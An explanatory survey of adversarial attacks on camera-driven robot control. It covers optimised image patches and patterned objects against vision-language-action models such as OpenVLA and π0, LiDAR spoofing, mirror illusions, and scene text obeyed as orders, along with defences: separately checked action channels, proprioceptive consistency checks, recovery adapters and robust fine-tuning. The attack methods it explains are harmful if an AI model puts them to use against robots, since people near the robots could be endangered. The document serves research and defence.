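# Robot control when perception is fooled: adversarial inputs, illusions and separately checked action channels

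## What does it mean for a robot's perception to be fooled?

A robot that works from camera images uses them to compute a description of its surroundings, such as where the cup stands, where the table ends and whether a hand is in the way, and chooses its movements based on that description. An input fools the robot's perception when it makes the description wrong enough to change the movement. The cause may be dirt on a lens, a mirror behind the table, a printed pattern designed for the purpose, or a laser aimed into a sensor. Image-recognition software makes the same kind of error, but the immediate result is a wrong label, whereas a robot acts on the error by moving, often near people. Roboticists and security researchers therefore want to know how easily perception goes wrong and whether the robot can still move safely, or even correctly, when it does.

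### From camera image to motor command

A robot arm at a kitchen table is instructed to pick up a cup. A camera captures an image, and software turns it into features (lists of numbers that summarise what each part of the image contains) or an explicit state estimate, such as "cup 40 cm ahead, 10 cm to the left". The controller uses these to compute an action. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies an arm for which an action is seven numbers: three small changes of position, three small rotations and one value that opens or closes the gripper. The motors carry out the action, which moves the arm and perhaps the cup, so the next image is different and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors measure next.

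After one bad movement, the controller can correct itself if the next image is accurate. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error builds up if the false input stays in view, because each wrong action shifts the arm and the camera's view, so the next image starts from a worse position. Speed also matters because the arm keeps moving between decisions. OpenVLA, a widely used open model for robot control, produces about six actions a second on a desktop graphics card, so a gripper travelling at half a metre per second covers about 8 cm between decisions.

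In a modular controller, a perception module passes on an explicit state estimate and a separate control law acts on it. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, steer a simulated aircraft along a runway in this way. A neural network takes in an image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the distance *p* from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error *θ*. One line of arithmetic then sets the steering angle in degrees:

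φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

Suppose the aircraft points straight ahead but is 5 metres off the centreline, so that *p* = 5. The control law gives −3.7 degrees, and the aircraft turns back towards the middle. If an altered image shifts the estimate to *p* = −5, the same law gives +3.7 degrees and steers the aircraft towards the edge. The law has worked as designed. The error is in the estimate of *p*, a single number that an engineer can log, compare with another instrument, or put bounds on.

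A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such convenient place to look, because it is a neural network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction directly to robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(*A* | *I*, ℓ, *q*). The policy π (the program that chooses actions) takes images *I*, an instruction ℓ and the robot's own bodily state *q*, and outputs *A*, usually a chunk of several future actions, so several movements may depend on one image. The state *q* comes from proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own body. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) lists the poses of the gripper and the base, and whether the gripper is open, as typical contents.

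Most VLA models contain a vision encoder that other researchers trained beforehand on large collections of images. The encoder resembles a perception module, but it outputs features, and no single feature need correspond to the distance between gripper and cup. Some models don't even have this encoder. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, NEO-VLA, in which a thin layer converts each 32-by-32-pixel square into one input for the main network. That network processes squares and words together, and the part that generates actions draws on many of its layers at once, so nobody can identify a layer where perception ends and action begins. An outside check on such a model has to rely on its actions and any other sensors the robot carries.

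### Noise, mirrors, patches and spoofed signals

Random noise is the mildest way for an input to mislead. Sensor grain pushes pixel values up and down with no relation to what the network computes, so the effects largely cancel. In a simplified case, an estimator adds up *n* pixel values, each with a weight of the same size *w*, positive or negative, and every pixel shifts up or down by ε. If the signs of the shifts are random, the sum typically changes by about ε*w*√*n*. If somebody matches the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε*wn*, which is √*n* times as much. That factor is about 11 for the 128 pixels of the runway image and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide, but they explain why a controller can pass every noise test and then fail on a pattern of the same strength that was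 computed to mislead it.

Ordinary scenes can also mislead a robot, without an attacker. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to a simulated manipulation benchmark, either upright beside the objects or as the tabletop itself, and ran five robot policies. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 60.8 to 72.5% of episodes. With mirrors, success fell by an average of 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, depending on the policy, and some arms reached for an object's reflection. Because a mirror is also a physical obstacle, the team tested two of the policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 120 matched trials with two mirrors, the reflections caused most of the harm to one policy, which failed 42 times with the mirrors but not the panels, and only 3 times with the panels but not the mirrors.

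Adding a depth camera does not always keep a robot from being fooled. *When Depth Lies* (2026) gave vision-language models both colour and depth data for scenes with mirrors, and the models judged the risk of collision substantially worse than people did. Mirrors are only one source of illusion. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) sorts naturally occurring "situational illusions" by setting, from classrooms and parking lots to deserts and beaches.

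An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker computes to cause an error. In the runway study, the attacker looks for a change Δ*y* to the image *y* that brings the network's output as close as possible to a false state of the attacker's choosing, while changing no pixel by more than ε. The pixels of an adversarial patch may take any colour, but they must stay within a small region, which the attacker can print. Wang and Han's team began with a patch of random colours. They repeatedly pasted it into recorded robot images, calculated which change of colour would push the predicted action further from the correct one, and made that change. They pasted the patch at random tilts and angles so that it would also work when a camera viewed it from an awkward side. The distance between the predicted and correct actions matters because the model divides each movement's range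 into 256 steps, and a push into the neighbouring step hardly moves the arm.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none and may at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find the worst case, as such access seems unrealistic for a robot in somebody else's factory. In the experiments of *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), patches grew more effective as the attacker knew more. But an attacker can also craft a patch on one model and use it against another, which researchers call transfer. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) considers an attacker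 who optimises a patch on a public VLA model and then shows it to a robot whose owner has privately adapted that same model. Keeping the adapted version secret then protects the robot less than its owner might hope.

An attacker's ability to alter the robot's input is separate from their knowledge of its model. A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has produced them, which on a real robot requires access to its software or data links. A physical attack changes the scene, for example by adding a printed patch. It requires only a printer and brief access to the robot's surroundings, but the patch must keep working across different distances, viewing angles and lighting, when partly covered, and as the robot moves. Either attack can use white-box knowledge, meaning complete knowledge of the model. An attacker with that knowledge might compute a patch but still have no way to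 deliver it except by printing it and taping it up in the scene.

Sensor spoofing makes a sensor report values that the attacker chooses. LiDAR measures distance *d* from the round-trip time *t* of a laser pulse, using *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. If a false echo replaces the true one and arrives 10 nanoseconds later, the surface appears 1.5 metres further away. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can detect the LiDAR's pulses with a photodiode and time their own to match, which lets them add false objects or hide real ones. This requires knowledge of the sensor's timing more than of the neural network that uses its data, though steering the robot to a particular place would require some of both. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes light patterns that corrupt a camera's signal before it becomes digital, so software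 that checks only for later tampering with the image file will miss the attack. An attacker inside the robot's network can write false readings directly.

Text in the scene poses a related but separate problem. If a model obeys a note on the wall that reads "drop the cup", the camera and the text recognition have both worked. Liu and colleagues class this as a failure of authority, because the model treated part of the scene as an order.

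A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle, as Feng and colleagues note, and the arm or car will brake just as hard for either. But an attacker, unlike a mirror, can study a defence after engineers install it and design the next attempt around it, which is called an adaptive attack. Good results against mirrors and noise are therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop adversarial patches.

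### What "reliable" can mean

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the arm and the cup, a person's hand is on the table just beyond the cup. A patch on the placemat makes the policy steer the arm past the cup towards the hand. A separate mechanism stops the arm 12 cm short of the hand, and the cup stays where it was. The robot has failed to fetch the cup, but if the requirement was to keep 10 cm away from people, it has met that requirement.

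Much confusion in this field comes from using the word "reliable" for both task success and safety. Task success means the cup ends up in the gripper, while safety means no limit is broken, whatever happens to the cup. Robotics researchers define safety precisely with a safe set, the set of states that satisfy the safety requirement. They choose a function *c*(*x*) of the true state *x*, and the safe set is all *x* with *c*(*x*) ≥ 0. For example, *c* could be the distance from gripper to hand minus 10 cm. The limit could also be on force or pressure, since standards for robots that share a workspace with people list how much of each a human body can take.

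The state has to include speed. A gripper 15 cm from the hand satisfies *c* ≥ 0, but if it approaches at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs *v*²/2*a* = 10 cm to stop and ends up 5 cm from the hand. Braking at 15 cm is therefore already too late to avoid breaking the rule. Rober and colleagues therefore work with a smaller set of states, those from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe against every disturbance they allow for. Since *c* applies to the true state, a fooled perception module can report a safe distance while the gripper is already too close.

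Measurements also show that a robot can succeed at its task without acting safely. In the mirror experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which moved the arm by calling motion tools, succeeded in 65.0% of episodes without a mirror and 62.5% with one, but it touched the mirror in 55% of the mirrored episodes. The success rates alone suggest robustness because the benchmark did not count contact as failure, but a user with a rule against touching the furniture would have. Safety without task success is easier to arrange, since an arm with its power off can't hurt anyone or fetch a cup.

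The remaining meaning is that the system stops when unsure. This can make a robot safer, but only if the system detects its uncertainty at the right moment. A spoofed sensor can make a perception model give a wrong answer with high confidence, so nothing triggers the stop. Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes while holding hot tea over somebody's wrist leaves that person at risk of a burn, and a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle may cause the collision it was meant to avoid. An attacker who can trigger the stop at will can easily put the robot out of use.

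### A separate check on the action

A checked action channel is a path, separate from the main policy, that approves, alters or replaces an action before it reaches the motors. In the kitchen, for example, the policy might propose moving the gripper 8 cm forward. The channel calculates the gripper's new position from the joint angles and gets the hand's position from another sensor. If the move would shrink the gap below 10 cm, the channel substitutes a command to stay put.

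A separate check on the robot's actions might still work when the camera is fooled, because it needs less information than the task does. It doesn't need to recognise a cup or interpret an instruction, and it may use measurements that an adversarial patch cannot alter. Wang and colleagues' defence relies on the joint angles of the robot's arm, which a patch cannot change even if it distorts the image features that a VLA model associates with the arm. They compute where the arm should appear in the image from these angles, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration. If the model's features place the arm somewhere else, they infer an attack.

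The argument assumes that proprioception is a trusted channel, meaning that the attacker cannot alter its measurements. This is reasonable when the attacker uses only paper and tape, but it may not be when the attacker has access to the robot's network. Researchers have also tested attacks on state information far less than attacks on perception. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve corrupted perception or raw sensor signals, and only 4 involve false state information such as joint readings or localisation.

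In the kitchen example, even perfect joint angles give the position of the gripper but not of the hand. If the channel gets the hand's position from the same camera that the paper patch has fooled, the patch can defeat both the policy and its check, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The channel then needs either another way to sense the hand or a justified limit on the camera's error.

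## How badly do current robot policies fail when their camera view is attacked?

In simulation, an adversarial patch covering 2 to 5% of the camera image can make a VLA model that normally completes most of its tasks fail almost all of them. Effects this large usually require computing the patch on the same model that controls the robot. Patches computed on a different model tend to reduce task completion less, sometimes hardly at all, and the few trials on real robots have mostly shown smaller effects than simulations. Almost all of these figures count unfinished tasks, so we can infer little from them about how often an attacked robot would endanger someone.

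### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin". It has four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where objects are placed, the Object suite varies which object the arm must handle, the Goal suite varies what the arm must do, and the Long suite has tasks with several stages. A run succeeds if the arm completes the task within a fixed number of steps. Research teams typically repeat each task 10 to 100 times.

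Even without an attack, the policies fail some of the time. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, who published the 2024 study of patches against robot arms, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of tasks across the four suites and only 53.7% on Long. Some teams therefore report an attack success rate, which leaves out the failures that would have happened anyway:

attack success rate = (*S*<sub>clean</sub> − *S*<sub>attack</sub>) / *S*<sub>clean</sub>

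Here *S* is the share of tasks completed. If *S* falls from 80% to 20%, the failure rate is 80% but the attack success rate is 75%. Papers in this field use both measures, so a reader who confuses them could misjudge which attack is stronger.

In these experiments, software pastes the patch into each image before the model receives it, usually at the same pixels throughout a run. The attack is therefore digital, even when the researchers have a printed sticker in mind.

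### Attackers who have the model

Wang and colleagues used white-box access to the whole network to compute patches that maximise the error in the robot's action. For each of the seven action values, their strongest objective picks whichever end of the permitted range lies further from the correct value. OpenVLA assigns a probability *p<sub>b</sub>* to each of its 256 steps *b*, and an average weighted by these probabilities gives a smooth prediction:

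*y*<sub>soft</sub> = Σ *p<sub>b</sub>* *b*

The attack then adjusts the patch to minimize (*y*<sub>soft</sub> − *y*<sub>far</sub>)², where *y*<sub>far</sub> is the end of the range farthest from the correct move. For example, if the correct move is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, the patch pushes the prediction towards −1. When the team attacked the three position values together, the success rate fell from 76.5% to zero. With a patch of random noise, it was still 71.7%, so covering part of the image explains little of the loss.

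The special objective was hardly necessary for that result, since an ordinary attack from image classification, which only pushes the model away from the correct step, also cut success to 0.5% or less. The special objective did make the wrong movements larger. When both attacks targeted movement along one axis, the average error was 21.0% of the largest possible error with the special objective and 14.1% with the ordinary attack.

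Another patch drives the prediction for one axis towards zero, which restricts the arm's movement along that axis. Success fell to 0.5%. On LIBERO, an arm that hardly moves in one direction therefore scores about the same as one that lunges to the end of its range, although the lunging arm would be more dangerous to a person standing nearby.

An attacker can also ignore the action and aim at the features that the vision encoder passes on. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced an attack of this kind called EDPA. It requires the encoder's weights, but not those of the much larger language model behind it, and the attacker need not know what kind of arm the robot has. The patch maximises two quantities. One is the difference between each image region's features with and without the patch. The other is the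 change in how well the image matches the instruction, which the team measures for image region *i* and instruction word *j* as

|cos(**p**<sub>i</sub>, **w**<sub>j</sub>) − cos(**p**′<sub>i</sub>, **w**<sub>j</sub>)|

The vector **p** holds the region's features without the patch, **p**′ holds them with the patch, and **w** holds the features of the word. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

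A 50-by-50-pixel patch, covering about 5% of the image, cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 74.7% to zero. The rate fell less for two other models, from 97.2% to 35.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning recipe, and from 85.4% to 53.9% for π0, which generates its actions differently. These two models receive a wrist-camera image as well as the main view, and Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each image. They suggest that the second view adds robustness. It may well, but the three models also differ in training and architecture, and the experiment did not separate these causes. All the tests were in simulation.

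The team also examined OpenVLA's attention weights, which determine how much each instruction word draws on each part of the image. The words normally draw on the arm and the objects. With the patch in view, their attention moved mostly to the patch, which is consistent with the model no longer connecting the instruction to what it refers to.

### Attackers with less access

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed patches to transfer between models. They computed the patches using OpenVLA and tested them on other models without using any information about those models' weights or training.

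Their argument is that different VLA models learn related features. Suppose a matrix *A* converts the first model's features into approximately those of the second. If the patch changes the first model's features by Δ*z*, the change Δ*g* in the second satisfies

‖Δ*g*‖ ≥ σ<sub>min</sub>(*A*) ‖Δ*z*‖ − ε

where σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest factor by which *A* scales any vector, and ε limits the error from whatever the matrix fails to capture. A patch that disturbs the first model's features strongly enough must therefore disturb the second's. The inequality promises nothing if σ<sub>min</sub> is close to zero or ε is large, however, and a change in features need not change the action. When Lu and colleagues fitted such a matrix, it explained about 65% of the variation in the second model's features. That is a real relationship, but a loose one.

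They therefore added terms to the objective that draw the attention of important instruction words to the patch. These terms also pull the patch's features towards those of phrases such as "pick up" and "left", so that the image suggests a different task from the one in the instruction.

Against an OpenVLA-OFT model fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites together, the patch cut success from 98.25% to 5.75%, while the older action-error patches left success at 41.25% or more. Against OpenVLA-OFT models fine-tuned on one suite each, the new patch cut success from 97.0% to 43.5%, and against π0 only from 92.0% to 86.0%. The harm depends on how closely the robot's model resembles the one the attacker used, and on the patch's size. For a patch computed from real-world images and tested on the separately tuned models, doubling its area from 5% to 10% of the image reduced success from 61.5% to 20.75%.

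Another approach to transfer builds on an observation by both Wang's and Xu's teams that their patches had come to resemble parts of a robot arm, although nothing in the objectives called for this. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that a VLA model has to locate its own arm in the image before it can work out how to move the arm to an object. A patch with the features of an arm would therefore give it a false starting point, and all later movements would be off as well. Comparing the arm's apparent position with its joint angles could reveal this kind of mismatch.

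Fu and colleagues built an attack around this idea. One part of its objective pushes the features in high-attention regions, which include the real arm, as far as possible from their normal values. The other pulls the patch's features toward those of words such as "robot" and "claw" and toward the average features of the real arm. When the team removed the first part, the attack became almost useless against other models, presumably because the real arm still stood out.

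The simplest evidence for their explanation is that a plain picture of a robot arm, pasted into the image without any optimisation, cut OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite from 84.0% to 33.8%. Random noise cut it only to 73.2%. The full attack, computed on the Spatial version of OpenVLA, cut average success across 11 models that the attacker had not used to 38.4%, compared with 62.5% for the best action-error patch.

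Results varied widely around that average. The four versions of UniVLA fell from 95.0% to 26.5%, but those of CronusVLA, which bases its actions on several frames, fell only from 91.8% to 79.0%. If every VLA model depended on finding its arm in the way Fu and colleagues describe, CronusVLA should have fallen further. The earlier frames may help it, but the team did not test this, nor did they try π0 or a real robot.

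An attacker might also know the model but see only the beginning of a job. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the action-error attack) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run, on LIBERO tasks with limits of 220 to 520 steps. The attacker places the patch where attention from the instruction words is strongest in the last available frame, then optimises it to shift attention away from the objects in the instruction and bend the arm's path. The finished patch stays in place for the rest of the run.

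With 40 frames of footage, this attack reached success rates of 71.7 to 89.7% against OpenVLA, depending on the suite. Three older attacks reached 46.1 to 61.9% with the same footage. With only 10 frames, the new attack's success rate ranged from 33.4% on the Spatial suite to 83.2% on the Object suite. A couple of seconds of footage can be enough if the attacker can also use the model's internal attention maps to place and optimise the patch.

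### Real robots and solid objects

The word "physical" can mislead in this literature, because several teams use it for patches that they computed from photographs of real scenes but tested in simulation. Wang and colleagues computed such patches from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots, and report that their strongest one reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO to zero. When Fu and colleagues re-ran that attack, OpenVLA still completed 64% of the tasks, compared with 74% without a patch.

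The two teams got closely matching results with patches computed from simulated images, so the method itself seems sound. The difference in their results with real images must come from some detail, such as the patch's position or the length of the optimisation, but neither paper identifies the cause. Until the cause is known, the 100% failure rate is weak evidence that a patch computed from real scenes will work elsewhere.

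Wang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on a real UR10e industrial arm with a fixed over-the-shoulder webcam, using tasks that involved grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials, less than half its rate in simulation. The team observed erratic movements that they consider a serious risk to people nearby, but the 43% includes every failed task, whether or not the arm moved erratically. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks on a real robot, three times each, and every run with their patch failed, wherever they put it. Nine runs show that the attack can work on hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often.

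A flat patch can turn away from the camera, a weakness that a solid object avoids. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, covered a ball of 3 cm radius with an optimised pattern and placed it in the workspace. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, they attacked π0 and RDT, another model that produces its actions by gradually refining random numbers.

Their attacker can run the models but cannot look inside them. To find out how to improve the pattern *P*, the attacker nudges every colour value up or down at random by a small amount *c*, runs the task, and then runs it again with every nudge reversed. With Δ for the random pattern of +1s and −1s, and *L* for a score that is lower when the attack does more harm, the estimated slope for each colour value *i* is

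[*L*(*P* + *c*Δ) − *L*(*P* − *c*Δ)] / (2*c*Δ<sub>i</sub>)

The pattern has 49,152 colour values. Two runs give a very noisy estimate for all of them at once, so the attacker needs many such estimates. The optimisation took about a week on one data-centre graphics card.

The score combined how far the arm strayed from its usual path, whether the task failed and how much the arm shook. On a clear table, the ball reduced the average success rate across 13 tasks by 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for π0. With random lighting and irrelevant objects on the table, both models' success rates fell from about a third to about 2%. The ball did less harm when it appeared in fewer camera views. For π0 on the clear table, the success rate fell by 18.6 points when the ball appeared in only one of the three views.

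The team then printed the ball and tested it on a real two-armed Aloha robot with five tasks. RDT's success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. These are the most substantial results on real hardware among these studies, but Yang and colleagues compare the patterned ball only with no ball and report no control trials with a plain one. Some of the drop could come from having any unfamiliar object in the workspace, so the results do not show how much of it the pattern caused.

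### Do flow-matching policies resist?

The weak transfer to π0 raised hopes that its way of producing actions protects it. Where OpenVLA picks each action value from a fixed list, π0 and its successor π0.5 use flow matching, which starts with random numbers in place of the action chunk and refines them in *K* = 10 small steps:

*A*<sup>τ+1/*K*</sup> = *A*<sup>τ</sup> + (1/*K*) *v*(*A*<sup>τ</sup>, *o*)

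Here *A*<sup>τ</sup> is the unfinished chunk, and *o* contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's bodily state. The network's output *v*, called a velocity, gives the direction in which to change the chunk. After ten steps, τ reaches 1 from its starting value of 0, and the chunk is ready to use.

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, cite an earlier benchmark in which π0 proved much more robust than OpenVLA to simple perturbations. They call this robustness "largely illusory", because earlier attacks had ignored the refinement process. Their own patch maximises the change in the velocity at the very first step:

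‖*v*(*A*<sup>0</sup>, *o*<sub>patched</sub>) − *v*(*A*<sup>0</sup>, *o*)‖²

Tae and Lee assume white-box access and place an adversarial patch over the gripper, at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's image. The patch measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. They computed it from 696 images of the Spatial suite and used it unchanged on all four suites. It reduced π0's average success from 95.0% to 0.2%, while a random patch of the same size made π0 fail only 3.7% of the tasks it could otherwise do. Against π0.5, they needed a patch with four times the area, which reduced success from 97.3% to under 1%.

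The first step matters so much because each later step builds on its result. Patches that targeted any one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while patches that targeted any one of the last four had almost no effect. Attacking the first three steps together was less effective than attacking the first alone, with average success rates of 77.5% and 99.8%. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicts between the patch changes that would most disturb each step. The changes for the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, so they partly cancel when added. Neighbouring steps conflict less, but the three-step attack reached 100% when they used a method that reduces such conflicts, which supports their explanation.

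They also traced what the arm did in five attacked runs. The gripper closed after 3.8 control steps on average, long before the arm was near anything, whereas it normally closed at around step 46. The arm then kept moving with the gripper closed. On average, it ended up 40.6 cm from its starting point and came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object. The simulated scenes contain no people, so it is unknown whether the gripper would have hit anyone.

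A comparison of attacks on π0 shows how much depends on what the attacker has.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Test | π0's success without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | LIBERO | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Tae and Lee, transferred patch | π0.5 | LIBERO | 95.0% | 72.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | π0's encoder | LIBERO | 85.4% | 53.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, patterned ball | Outputs of π0 and RDT | Real robot | 60.2% | 28.4% |
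| Tae and Lee, direct attack | All of π0 | LIBERO | 95.0% | 0.2% |

Patch size and test difficulty vary between rows, so small differences in the results mean little. But the bottom row refutes the claim that flow matching alone makes a policy robust. The top two rows show that π0 resists patches computed on other models fairly well. A patch computed on π0 also transferred poorly to π0.5, breaking only 8.9% of its tasks even at the larger size. Tae and Lee conclude that both models share the weakness but that exploiting it takes a patch specific to each model.

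Tae and Lee did not test their patch on a privately fine-tuned copy of π0, which would resemble the attacker's model much more closely than π0.5 does. The experiments on OpenVLA-OFT suggest that a patch can still work after fine-tuning, but they used a different attack on a different family of models.

A grey version of the DRIFT patch, which blends into the dark gripper, still reached a 100% attack success rate, although it needed about twice as much change in pixel values as the brightly coloured one. A real sticker on the gripper could plausibly stay in the same place in the image, because the gripper and the wrist camera move together. But the study took place entirely in simulation, and nobody has yet shown that the patch still works when it is printed and exposed to reflections and changing light.

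### Why the harm outlasts the patch

A person who notices an adversarial patch can peel it off, and software may be able to mask it, but neither returns the arm to where it would have been. If the patch has already made the gripper close too early or hit a drawer, the policy must continue from a position that may be unlike anything in its training data.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, pasted EDPA patches into both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT and ran it on LIBERO's Long and Goal suites. With the patch present throughout, the success rate fell from 91.0% to 9.0% on Long and from 94.0% to 20.0% on Goal. In the main experiment, they removed the patch partway through a run and let the unchanged policy continue with clean images in the steps that remained.

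They timed the attack from when the patch began to affect the robot's actions, since a patch may be visible for some time before then. At each action chunk, they compared the model's action with and without the patch. They counted the attack as started when the difference exceeded the 95th percentile of what a random patch causes for two chunks in a row. An action chunk has eight steps and lasts 0.4 seconds, so five chunks last two seconds of robot time.

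A fair comparison requires the simulator to resume from exactly the right state. LIBERO's standard snapshot omits the gripper controller's internal command, the latest camera observation and some settings for the fixtures' position and appearance. Without the fixture settings, some pixels differed by up to 198 out of 255, even though the saved physics was identical. Wu and colleagues added the missing parts and checked that a resumed run repeated the original actions exactly.

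Lower success after an attack could have dull explanations. The patch hides part of the image, and any error of the same size might push the arm equally far off course. The team therefore ran several controls from the same starting points. One used a random patch of the same size in the same place. Two others used clean images but added errors directly to the actions. If ρ is the average size of the error that the adversarial patch caused at a given chunk, the added error was

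η = ρ **u** / *m*(**u**)

where **u** is a random direction and *m* the mean absolute value of its entries. In the deviation-matched control, the team drew a new direction at every chunk. In the fixed-direction control, they kept one direction for the whole episode, because a steady push carries an arm further than pushes that partly cancel. The table gives the share of Long episodes that the policy could still complete.

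| Chunks after the attack began | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction errors | Deviation-matched errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Runs that never had a patch or an added error all succeeded in this comparison, so a shortage of remaining steps cannot by itself explain the losses. After five chunks, the gap between the adversarial patch and the fixed-direction control was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3) in a sample of 69 episodes. On Goal, the patch did little lasting harm at first, but after five chunks only 39.3% of episodes were recoverable, compared with 85.4% for fixed-direction errors and 93.3% for deviation-matched ones.

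The older OpenVLA model showed a similar effect. After five chunks, it recovered in 3.0% of episodes with the adversarial patch and 42.4% with the random one. Wu and colleagues did not run the two action-error controls on this model, so the comparison rules out only one other explanation, that the patch caused the failures just by covering part of the image.

It is still unclear why the adversarial errors are so much worse. They are steadier than errors from a random patch. On Long, the cosine between errors at neighbouring chunks averaged 0.813, compared with 0.370 for the random patch. Steadiness alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the fixed-direction errors were steady by design and most of those runs recovered. The patch may concentrate its errors where they hurt the task most, for instance in the gripper command, while a random direction spreads them over all seven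 action values. The controls would not detect this because they match only the average size of the error. DRIFT's early grasps make this explanation plausible, but they come from a different attack on a different model.

"Unrecoverable" also has a narrow meaning here. No object left the workspace in any run, and every failure came from running out of steps, so the policy might have completed some of these tasks with more time. On Long, the attacked arm was in contact with the scene for an average of 8.9 steps, compared with 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 in clean runs. More contact could be more dangerous, but the team did not measure force or damage.

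The same team then tested how much a quick response could help. They trained a "recovery adapter", a small set of extra weights that changes the policy's behaviour while the patch stays in view. They collected training states from attacked runs, at points where the original policy would succeed if the patch disappeared but fail if it stayed. The adapter learned to take the patched image and produce the action the original policy would have chosen from the clean one. The team tested it on new patches, switching it on at a set time after the attack began.

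On Long, the original policy succeeded in 7.7% of these episodes. Switching on the adapter after one chunk raised success to 47.4%, but waiting five chunks raised it to only 20.5%. On Goal, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% with a one-chunk delay and to 39.3% with a five-chunk delay. The exact percentages are uncertain because each run covered only 26 episodes on Long and 28 on Goal, with three training runs per method, but the longer delay led to much lower success in both suites.

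Ordinary fine-tuning on images with patches, a defence other teams have tried against these attacks, did about as well as the adapter. On Long, it reached 48.7% when switched on after one chunk and 21.8% after five. The choice between these training methods mattered far less than the 1.6 seconds between the two switch-on times. Wu and colleagues set those times by hand, but a working robot would first have to detect the attack, and the longer that took, the less likely it would be to finish the task.

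## Can the policy itself be hardened against visual attack?

Training the policy to resist attacks and cleaning every image before the policy uses it both help, and neither requires detecting an attack first. Retraining on patches has restored most of the task success lost to similar patches, but a policy hardened against one attack can remain almost defenceless against another. Certification, a newer method, can prove that a small enough patch had little influence on an action, whatever the patch's pattern. The proof shows only that the action is close to the one the policy would have chosen without the patch, and that action might also have been dangerous.

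### Training on attacked images

Xu and colleagues, who designed the EDPA attack on the vision encoder's features, also proposed a defence. They retrain the encoder *E* and leave the rest of OpenVLA unchanged. For a clean image *v* and the same image with a patch, *v*′, the training minimizes

½‖*E*(*v*) − *E*<sub>0</sub>(*v*)‖² + ½‖*E*(*v*′) − *E*<sub>0</sub>(*v*)‖²

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is the original encoder. The first term keeps the features of clean images where the rest of the model expects them. The second pulls the features of patched images back towards the clean ones. The patch keeps changing during training and restarts from random colours every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder does not simply memorise one pattern.

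This raised OpenVLA's average success under EDPA patches from zero to 34.2% and lowered its success on clean images by about 1.5 percentage points. Success under attack ranged from 60.6% on LIBERO's Spatial suite to 8.8% on Long.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that grasping depends on a few parts of the image, mainly the gripper and the object, so a defence should protect the model's attention to them. They first built a patch that draws attention to itself while the model computes an action. For the defence, they ran the original model on clean images and a trainable copy on patched versions, and penalised the copy during training when its attention or features differed from the original's. The table shows average success rates on LIBERO, with patches covering about 5% of the image.

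| OpenVLA version | Clean images | EDPA patch | Attention patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained by the method of Xu and colleagues | 73.2% | 34.2% | 3.4% |
| Retrained by Zhang and colleagues | 76.5% | 72.6% | 71.4% |

The attention term provides most of the protection. Removing it cut success on the Spatial suite under the attention patch from 83.0% to 12.5%.

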